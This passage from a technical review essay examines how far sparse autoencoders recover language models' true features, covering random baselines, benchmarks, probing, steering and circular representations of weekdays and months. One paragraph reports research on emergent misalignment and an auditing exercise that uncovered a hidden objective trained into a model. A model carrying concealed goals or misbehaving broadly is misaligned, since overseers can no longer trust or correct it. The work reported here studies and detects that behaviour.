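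A second measurement by Heap and colleagues, of how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens, did separate the networks. In random networks, latents mostly responded to one token or a few, even in late layers. In trained networks the spread grew with depth, and some latents had both a wide spread and a high description score. Those latents are better candidates for something the network has computed. A wide spread alone is weak evidence, because the control had the widest spread of all.

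Random networks are also a harder baseline to beat in some domains than in others. Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from a trained chess model than from a random one. A board position depends on many moves, so latents for single tokens would capture little of it.

### SAEs with random parts

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* keeps the trained language model and randomises part of the SAE instead. It compares ordinary SAEs with three restricted versions:

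- **Frozen decoder.** The decoder vectors stay at their random starting values, and only the rest of the SAE learns.
- **Frozen encoder.** The encoder rows stay random, so each latent responds to a random direction. Only its threshold and decoder vector can adapt.
- **Soft-frozen decoder.** Each decoder vector can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value.

The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents, about 160 of them active, on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The probing columns give the accuracy of classifiers that use one or five latents, where guessing would score 0.5. The editing test, RAVEL, swaps latent values between prompts. After an edit to "Paris", for example, the model should place the city in Japan but still say that its people speak French. The score averages the success rates for changing the intended attribute and preserving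 the others.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

Description scores differed even less, at 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. With a frozen encoder, about 30% of latents still scored above 0.7. Apparently, a random direction can be easy to describe if the few tokens with the largest activations along it happen to be similar.

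The abstract overstates the results when it says that the baselines "match" fully trained SAEs. It compares the trained SAE with whichever baseline did best on each test, but no single baseline did well on all of them. With five latents, the soft-frozen SAE lost more than a third of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing. The paper's significance tests, with three seeds per SAE, favoured the fully trained version in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing with one latent and 20 of 30 for editing.

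The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. A vector with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a true feature at right angles to that starting point. By comparison, the best match to that feature among 73,728 random vectors in 2,304 dimensions would be only about 0.09. The paper's calculation that soft-frozen vectors have almost no chance of aligning closely with a given feature is correct, but training can still move them far towards it. The fully frozen versions are the cleaner test, and they did clearly worse at reconstruction and editing.

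On Llama 3 8B, the editing scores are weak evidence about any of the SAEs. An edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5, because it would preserve every attribute and change none. The fully trained SAEs scored 0.53, and one frozen-decoder SAE scored 0.485 even though it explained none of the variance and its latents were useless for probing.

If an SAE with largely random directions gets a description score of 0.88, a score of 0.90 is weak evidence that the other SAE's directions are right. High explained variance is also weak evidence. On the paper's synthetic data, with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, a BatchTopK SAE explained about 67% of the variance but matched only three features with a cosine similarity above 0.8.

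The paper presents these results as a criticism of the tests, not of SAEs in general. It recommends that anyone proposing a new kind of SAE train the three baselines alongside it and report the gap on each test.

### How far benchmark scores can be trusted

*SAEBench* combines many of these tests, and researchers often use it to decide which kind of SAE is better. In an audit, Chanin advised against two of its tests but found sparse probing more trustworthy. On synthetic data, SAEs that matched the true directions more closely generally had higher probing scores. The rank correlation between the two was above 0.8 for classifiers that used 16 latents to detect combinations of features.

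But an SAE can score almost perfectly on probes for known concepts even when its dictionary is rather poor. Nearly every trained SAE was more than 99% accurate at detecting a single feature with 16 latents, yet the average cosine similarity between their decoder vectors and the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

Chanin couldn't check description scores or RAVEL this way, because both need real language. Nobody has shown that SAEs with more accurate dictionaries score higher on these tests.

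Small differences between SAEs are also hard to measure. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE on Gemma-2-2B with three seeds each. Only seven of 34 measures separated the variants reliably, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several others, the best variant was different for each seed. The most reliable test of concepts was Kantamneni and colleagues' version of sparse probing, which uses 113 datasets instead of five.

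### Finding known concepts

Kantamneni and colleagues compared SAEs with the methods people would otherwise use. They used 113 datasets, with tasks such as predicting whether a headline made the front page, whether a sentence is grammatical or whether an athlete plays basketball. They trained classifiers on up to 128 latents from public SAEs for Gemma-2-9B and compared them with five kinds of classifier trained directly on the model's activations, including ordinary logistic regression.

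To make the comparison fair, they imagined someone who tries several methods on validation data and keeps the best. If SAE classifiers are ever the right choice, adding them to the available methods should help. With plenty of balanced data, this person would have chosen an SAE classifier for 14 of the 113 datasets, and having that option would have slightly lowered average performance on new data.

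Kantamneni and colleagues expected SAEs to do better in difficult conditions. If a concept has its own latent, a few examples should be enough to find that latent, while logistic regression has to learn thousands of weights. But SAEs gave no average improvement when examples were scarce or one class was rare, and they did no better than logistic regression when some labels were wrong. On eight datasets whose test examples differed from the training examples, SAEs often did worse.

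One of these datasets labels texts by whether they contain the phrase "living room". A single latent detected the phrase with an AUC of 0.99 in English, but only 0.64 after translation into French, because it never fired on the French phrase. The network may have separate features for the two languages, in which case the latent is right and the label is too broad. Or it may have one shared feature that the SAE has split by language. The classifier would fail in the same way in both cases, so this test can't distinguish between them.

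Anthropic researchers reported in 2024 that SAE classifiers that combined information from all the tokens in a text could slightly outperform ordinary classifiers. Kantamneni and colleagues found that, on 19.6% of datasets, such SAE classifiers beat baselines that used only the last token. When the baselines could also use all the tokens, the share fell to 8.7%.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a similar conclusion in March 2025. They tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those in the training data. SAEs did worse than linear probes, which also take much less compute. Because of this and related work, the team lowered the priority of fundamental SAE research for the time being.

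These results count against using SAEs as detectors, but they are only weak evidence about whether SAEs recover a network's true features. An SAE's code is computed from the activation vector, so it can't contain information that isn't already available to a classifier on the activations. Even a perfect dictionary could help only by making the relevant information easier to find. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that this advantage might be small even with the true features. A labelled concept may also depend on many features, in which case no single latent should match it.

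The failure with scarce data is the most informative, because a latent for the right concept should help most there. It suggests that current latents rarely match the concepts people want to detect. The mismatch could come from the SAE or from the network itself.

### Steering

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested whether latents can control what a model writes. For each of four layers across two Gemma 2 models, they took 500 automatically generated descriptions of Gemma Scope latents. They gave the model ordinary instructions while pushing its activations along a latent's decoder vector. A second language model gave each response separate scores of 0, 1 or 2 for including the described concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any one makes the overall score zero.

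For steering, asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, followed by fine-tuning, and SAEs were not competitive. SAEs also did worse than difference-in-means, a simple method that subtracts the average activation on texts without a concept from the average on texts with it. They did worse than it at both steering and detecting concepts, even though the supervised methods had only 144 labelled examples per concept.

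The comparison depends on the descriptions being right. If a latent for Italy has the description "names of researchers", a response about Italy gets no points for the concept. Dana Arad, Aaron Mueller and Yonatan Belinkov also argued in 2025 that the latents that detect a concept well are often not the ones that produce it. They proposed an output score, which measures whether activating a latent makes the model more likely to produce the words that the latent's decoder vector favours. Leaving out latents with low output scores made steering two to three times as effective, which brought it close to supervised methods.

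Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, also improved the labels. They compared the activity of latents in Gemma-2-9B with the tags users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. After removing rare tags and latents with low output scores, they kept the 50 best matches between latents and tags on each site and tuned the steering strength for each match. On several sites, the chosen latents steered about as well as LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, but not as well as prompting.

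The output score mattered only modestly. Latents that matched a tag well also steered better than randomly chosen ones, even under their old automatic descriptions. Matching a tag does not require a latent to affect the output, so this result suggests that at least some latents capture directions that the network both represents and uses.

But Jørgensen and Hansen chose a few dozen latents from a dictionary of about 131,000, so their results apply to the best latents rather than typical ones. The tags also seem to be easier concepts, since prompting scored higher with them too. AxBench's poor results may be due as much to the descriptions as to the decoder vectors.

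Even excellent steering would not show that an SAE had recovered the network's true features, because a direction can change the output by overlapping enough with the right features, even if it also overlaps with others. Difference-in-means vectors steer well, but nobody claims that they form the network's own dictionary. On Gemma-2-2B, the soft-frozen SAE was as good at editing as the fully trained one, although each of its decoder vectors had to stay within 37 degrees of a random direction.

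### Discovering unknown concepts

Several of the researchers who later ran the embedding-model experiments, including Kenny Peng and Jon Kleinberg, interpreted the negative results differently. Their 2025 position paper, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*, argues that the failures mostly concern concepts people had already specified. Someone who can label examples of a concept can train a classifier for it and doesn't need an SAE, but an SAE can suggest concepts that nobody had thought to look for.

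Kantamneni and colleagues found two latents that revealed problems in labelled datasets. One seemed to respond to ungrammatical sentences, but its activations often didn't match the labels in a standard grammar dataset. Many of those labels were wrong, and on the mislabelled sentences the latent was more accurate than logistic regression. The other latent separated human text from ChatGPT text, but responded mainly to full stops. The ChatGPT samples were more likely to end with one, which gave an unintended clue to their source.

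Logistic regression could reveal both problems too, once the researchers knew to examine its strongest examples. So the SAE's advantage was mostly convenience, because its latents already had descriptions that people could browse. Kantamneni and colleagues also point out that an SAE can break a classifier into separate patterns, while logistic regression gives only one combined direction.

Discovery is also less demanding than recovery, because a latent can be useful for finding patterns in a collection of texts even if it reflects the text and not the network's computation. But for researchers who want to learn what the network is doing, the latent is only a hypothesis that they have to test by intervening on the network.

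AI labs have continued to use SAEs in this exploratory way. In 2025, OpenAI researchers used them to look for the causes of emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave much more broadly. They found latents associated with the change and tested them by steering. In an Anthropic exercise the same year, investigators used an SAE to help uncover a hidden objective that colleagues had trained into a model.

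Google DeepMind also kept working on SAEs after changing its priorities, and released the Gemma Scope 2 collection later in 2025. The Qwen Team followed with Qwen-Scope in 2026. These releases show that the laboratories still find SAEs worth training and sharing, but SAEs can be useful for generating hypotheses even if many of their latents don't match the network's features.

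## When a network's variables are not sparse directions

The recovery theorems all assume that each true feature has one fixed direction and varies only in strength. A cyclic variable, such as the time of the week, doesn't fit this assumption well, because Sunday night is next to Monday morning. If a network stores the time as a point on a circle, no dictionary of separate directions is correct, but an SAE will still return one, and it may look very good.

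### A circle with one active latent

Suppose that the circle has radius 1 and lies in a plane of the activation space. An SAE has m decoder vectors, evenly spaced around the circle, and may use one latent per input. No input is then more than an angle of π/m away from the nearest decoder vector. For an input at angle θ from that vector, the best activation is cos θ, which leaves an error of length sin θ. The worst relative error is therefore

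sin(π/m)

This is 0.43 for m = 7 and 0.045 for m = 70. The average squared error falls from about 6% to 0.07% of the squared length. A Top-1 encoder whose rows equal the decoder vectors computes the best codes exactly, so the error does not come from the encoder.

With seven latents, each covers one day, and with 70, each covers about two and a half hours, so a reader might correctly describe one of them as "late Tuesday morning". Widening the SAE divides the circle into smaller pieces. This improves reconstruction and makes each latent look more specific, but no latent matches the network's only variable here, which is the position on the circle.

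Comparing two runs would not reveal the problem either. If the inputs cover the circle evenly, the dictionary can rotate freely, like the earlier three vectors at 120 degrees, so the position of the pieces is arbitrary. But every latent in one run is within an angle of π/m of some latent in the other, so their cosine similarity is at least 0.90 for m = 7 and 0.999 for m = 70. Both values are well above the threshold of 0.7 that several of the seed comparisons used.

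If two latents can be active at once, three decoder vectors at 120 degrees reproduce the whole circle exactly. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* proves a general version of this contrast. Suppose that a feature fills part of a sphere in q dimensions, and that the SAE can use at most k latents for it, with k less than q. To reach a relative error of ε, the SAE needs a number of latents that grows at least as fast as

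(1/ε)^((q − k)/k)

With one active latent, reducing the error tenfold takes ten times as many latents for the circle and a hundred times as many for a sphere in three dimensions. The growth stops once k reaches q, because a fixed set of directions can then represent every point.

Most SAEs have dozens of active latents, so this theorem doesn't require them to divide a circle into pieces, but an L1 penalty still encourages it. Four latents along the positive and negative axes reproduce the circle exactly, with an average total activation of 1.27. Seven evenly spaced latents lower this to 1.07, and 70 lower it almost to 1. Wide L1 SAEs split independent features for the same reason. TopK training also favors using fewer active latents for the circle, which leaves more for other features.

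### Circles in language models

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for multi-dimensional features in real networks. They call such a feature irreducible if no shift and rotation splits it into statistically independent parts, or into parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude, for example, would count as two features if they varied independently.

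Engels et al. expected an SAE to cover an irreducible multidimensional feature with many similar decoder vectors, so they grouped latents by cosine similarity, reconstructed activations from one group at a time and examined the resulting shapes. In layer 7 of GPT-2 small, 1,000 groups included one for days of the week, one for months and one for years of the 20th century, each arranged in order around a circle. The points also varied in intensity, which made the shape more like a cone. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months, but they inspected about 2,000 of its groups and found no other clear case.

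To test whether models use the circles, they asked the models questions such as which day is two days after Monday. They moved the activation for "Monday" to another day's position on the circle and set everything outside that plane to its average. In early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation vector. The plane they had found by grouping SAE latents worked nearly as well as one fitted to labelled prompts. It also worked two layers earlier, where the fitted plane failed. A group of latents can therefore recover a subspace that none of them represents alone.

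The interventions by Engels and colleagues show that the model gets the day or month in the question from the plane, but they don't show that it finds the answer by moving around the circle. Their conclusion that the circles are the fundamental unit of computation in these tasks therefore goes further than this evidence. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B represents months in a circle but counts forward using ordinary base-10 addition. For six months after August, it computes 14 and then converts that to February.

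### How SAEs divide a continuous variable

*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* selected 77 latents from an SAE for Mistral 7B based on their responses to month names. The 12 that contributed most to the representation of months supplied only 28% of the set's activation, so changing any one latent would leave most of the month variable unchanged.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied this more systematically in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*. A manifold is a smooth curve or surface, or its equivalent in more dimensions. An SAE captures a manifold if a small, fixed group of latents reconstructs all of it, using no more latents than the surrounding subspace has dimensions. It can instead tile the manifold with latents that each cover a small region. They call the case in between dilution, where many latents overlap and no small group can reconstruct the whole manifold.

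In one experiment, researchers trained five kinds of SAE on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B and tested them on variables such as years, colours and temperature. On average, explained variance kept rising as they added latents, even when the number of latents was well above the dimension of each manifold's subspace, so these SAEs were in the diluted state. For the year variable, some latents responded to the last digit, becoming active every ten years, while others carried information about the decade.

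It may be possible to identify afterwards which latents belong to the same manifold. Bhalla and colleagues took three latents each for colours, days and temperature and compared ways of sorting them into the right groups. Statistics on which latents are active together worked best, while the similarity of decoder vectors failed. The test covered only nine latents, but it suggests that the search of GPT-2 and Mistral, which relied on similar decoder vectors, could have missed other manifolds.

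Another option is to build an SAE from small subspaces instead of single vectors, as *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* does. One of its subspaces contained the full ring of months. In matched comparisons on GPT-2, this design reduced feature absorption but reconstructed activations less accurately.

### What each encoder can find

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) argues that the choice of encoder limits which concepts an SAE can find, however well it is trained. Each latent is active in a region of activation space. A latent can respond to a single concept only if the inputs with that concept fit a region of a shape the encoder can produce.

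A ReLU or JumpReLU latent is active on one side of a flat boundary, where w · x exceeds a threshold. These encoders can therefore only isolate concepts that a flat boundary separates from everything else. A TopK latent is active wherever its dot product is among the K largest. Without offsets, the length of x doesn't affect this ranking, so TopK separates concepts by angle. TopK also activates the same number of latents for every input, which doesn't suit concepts of different dimensions.

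Suppose one concept lies at distance 1 along some direction and another at distance 3. A ReLU latent that points outward and is active at 1 is also active at 3. A latent that points inward can be active at 1 but not at 3, but then it is also active at the origin and everywhere on the other side of it. In a two-dimensional experiment, ReLU and JumpReLU latents detected an outlying cluster perfectly but never exceeded an F1 score of about 0.5 on one nearer the centre. In another experiment, with clusters of 6 to 126 dimensions, TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when K was larger than the cluster's dimension.

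Hindupur and colleagues then designed SpaDE, an SAE whose latents respond to the distance from learned points. The number of active latents can vary. SpaDE detected both the outer and the inner cluster perfectly, which supports their claim that no encoder suits every geometry.

It is less clear whether language models have the geometries on which ReLU and TopK fail. The experiments use concepts that exclude one another, so each input belongs to a single cluster. If an activation is a sum of dozens of features, a feature usually has no cluster of its own, and a threshold along its direction is a natural way to detect it. The whole code may also still represent a concept that a single latent fails to capture.

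### Latents spent on curves

If wider SAEs keep cutting common curves into smaller pieces, they may have few latents left for rarer features. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, worked out when this would happen. They assume that each latent serves one feature and that the features occupy perpendicular subspaces. The expected loss is then

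Σ pᵢ Lᵢ(nᵢ), summed over all features i

where pᵢ is the probability that feature i is active and Lᵢ(nᵢ) is the loss on that feature when it has nᵢ latents. An ordinary on-off feature needs one latent and gains nothing from a second. If all features were like this, an SAE would simply learn the most common ones, one latent each.

Each additional latent assigned to a curved feature may reduce the loss a little more. If the feature is common, this can lower the total loss more than learning a new, rare feature would. Suppose that the frequency pᵢ of the i-th most common feature falls as 1/i^(1 + α), and that the loss on each feature falls as 1/n^β when n latents are assigned to it. When β is greater than α, the number of features learned still grows in proportion to the width m. When β is smaller, it grows only as m^((1 + β)/(1 + α)). In a simulation with α = 0.5 and a small β, where only the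 most common feature was curved, an SAE with 100 million latents learned 3 million features.

A circle alone is unlikely to cause this. With one active latent, the squared error on a circle falls as 1/m², so adding latents soon brings almost no further improvement. Spheres in more dimensions are worse, and Michaud and colleagues measured a β of only about 0.05 for hollow spheres in six to eight dimensions.

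They suggest that α could be 0.5 to 0.7, based on how quickly activation frequency falls with rank among the latents of two Gemma Scope SAEs. But the slope in their formula is −(1 + α), so the slopes they report, −0.57 and −0.74, would make α negative and put these SAEs in the harmless case. They also note that the frequencies of latents may differ from those of the true features.

Their strongest evidence against the problem comes from features that vary in intensity. When the points lay at different distances from the centre, between 0.5 and 2, ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs stopped improving after about two latents per dimension. The flat boundaries in Hindupur and colleagues' analysis may explain this. A latent that is active at distance 0.5 along its own direction is also active at distance 2 in any direction within 75 degrees of it, so it can't cover a narrow range of directions. The circles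 in GPT-2 do vary in intensity, which is reassuring, but TopK SAEs separate points by angle, so they may not have the same protection.

If an SAE tiles a curve with many latents, many of its decoder vectors should also be nearly parallel. For 70 latents evenly spaced on a circle, neighbours have a cosine similarity of 0.996. Few latents had a neighbour this close in the Gemma Scope SAEs that Michaud and colleagues examined, and in one SAE they checked in detail, the close neighbours were all dead. Many more latents had close neighbours in an SAE for InceptionV1, though these could be simple duplicates. Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs waste many latents on tiling curves.

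### The part that SAEs leave unexplained

Even very wide SAEs don't reconstruct activations perfectly, and the remaining error has some structure. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) found that a linear map from the activation vector could predict about half of the error vector, although the share varied widely between SAEs. Narrow and wide SAEs mostly reconstructed the same tokens badly.

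In middle layers of Gemma 2, the part of the SAE error that the linear map couldn't predict stayed roughly constant as the SAEs got wider at a fixed sparsity. SAEs trained on this part reconstructed it less well than SAEs trained on the predictable part, and their latents were harder to interpret. Solving for better codes reduced the unpredictable part only slightly, so the one-pass encoder is not its main cause. The researchers suspect that this part contains fewer features that a wider SAE could still learn.

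The error that width doesn't remove could come from curved features, but these results don't rule out noise or components that are active on nearly every input. A low-dimensional curve would be a poor explanation by itself, since an SAE can quickly reduce the error on a circle by adding latents.

In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) looked for a link between SAE error and the geometry of activations across 844 Gemma Scope SAEs. For each layer of two Gemma 2 models, they estimated the activations' local dimension and their curvature, meaning how far they bend away from a flat surface. In the larger model, curvature alone accounted for 93% of the variation between layers in how quickly error fell with SAE width. To separate the effects of dimension and curvature, they then trained SAEs on 150 synthetic manifolds. In these experiments, dimension mostly determined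 how quickly error fell, while curvature better predicted how much error remained at the largest width.

The synthetic results show that curvature can limit reconstruction. The Gemma results are harder to interpret because they come from measuring the whole cloud of activations rather than individual features. If nearby activations are sums of different sets of features, the cloud may look curved even though every feature is a straight line.

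### Many small features or one curved feature

The linear representation hypothesis can accommodate circles fairly easily. A circle lies in a fixed plane, the vector in that plane adds to those of other features, and a later layer can read either coordinate with a weighted sum. Engels and colleagues agree that their circles are linear in this sense and object only to the claim that every feature is one-dimensional. The recovery theorems still wouldn't apply if the two coordinates were counted as separate features, because they would nearly always be active together and any rotated pair of axes would work equally well.

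Most of the failures in earlier sections don't require curved features. SAEs absorb, mix and miss features even in synthetic data where every feature is a single direction. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that manifolds explain why dictionaries differ between runs, why steering with single latents often fails and why latents are hard to describe. Manifolds may well contribute to these problems.

An apparent curve could also be a row of separate features whose directions happen to overlap. A plot of the average activation for each day can't distinguish these cases, because a smooth curve fits seven points either way. If the variable is continuous, some inputs should fall between the points, and positions there should have intermediate meanings. Moving an activation gradually along the curve in an early layer should also change later layers gradually. Comparing SAEs of different widths might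 help too, because extra latents would keep dividing an evenly filled circle, in different places in each run, but wouldn't be expected to keep dividing a circle with only seven separate states.

In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) ran several tests of this kind on weekdays, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. When they moved an activation around the ring in layer 2, the later layers changed little near each weekday and quickly between weekdays. The same movement in layer 28, close to the output, had a smoother effect, so smooth steering in a late layer is weak evidence of a continuous variable.

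Gupta and colleagues found little sign that the gaps between days on the ring mean anything. Engels and colleagues had reported that phrases such as "very late on Monday" shift the activation towards the next day. Gupta and colleagues also saw such shifts, but clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" had similar effects. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by about a minute, while an equally large step in a direction outside the ring changed it by one to two hours. Uncertainty between two days mostly moved the activation towards the centre, along the line for one of the days.

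In ordinary web text, activations for the same weekday were widely scattered, mostly because the surrounding words shifted the activations for all seven days together. After the researchers subtracted this shift, seven separate clusters remained. For this model, an SAE with one latent per weekday may therefore be close to correct, in which case it would be a mistake to count those latents as fragments of a circle. The evidence is limited because low sensitivity has not yet been proven to indicate a separate state, and there are only seven weekdays.

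Quantities with many ordered values are better candidates for curved features. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2026) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model represents the number of characters so far on the line as a position on a curved manifold, which families of sparse features divide into ranges. Attention heads then twist the manifold to estimate how much room is left. Interventions confirmed this account. Describing the twist one latent at a time would take a separate rule for each combination of character count and line width, whereas a single transformation of the manifold covers them all.
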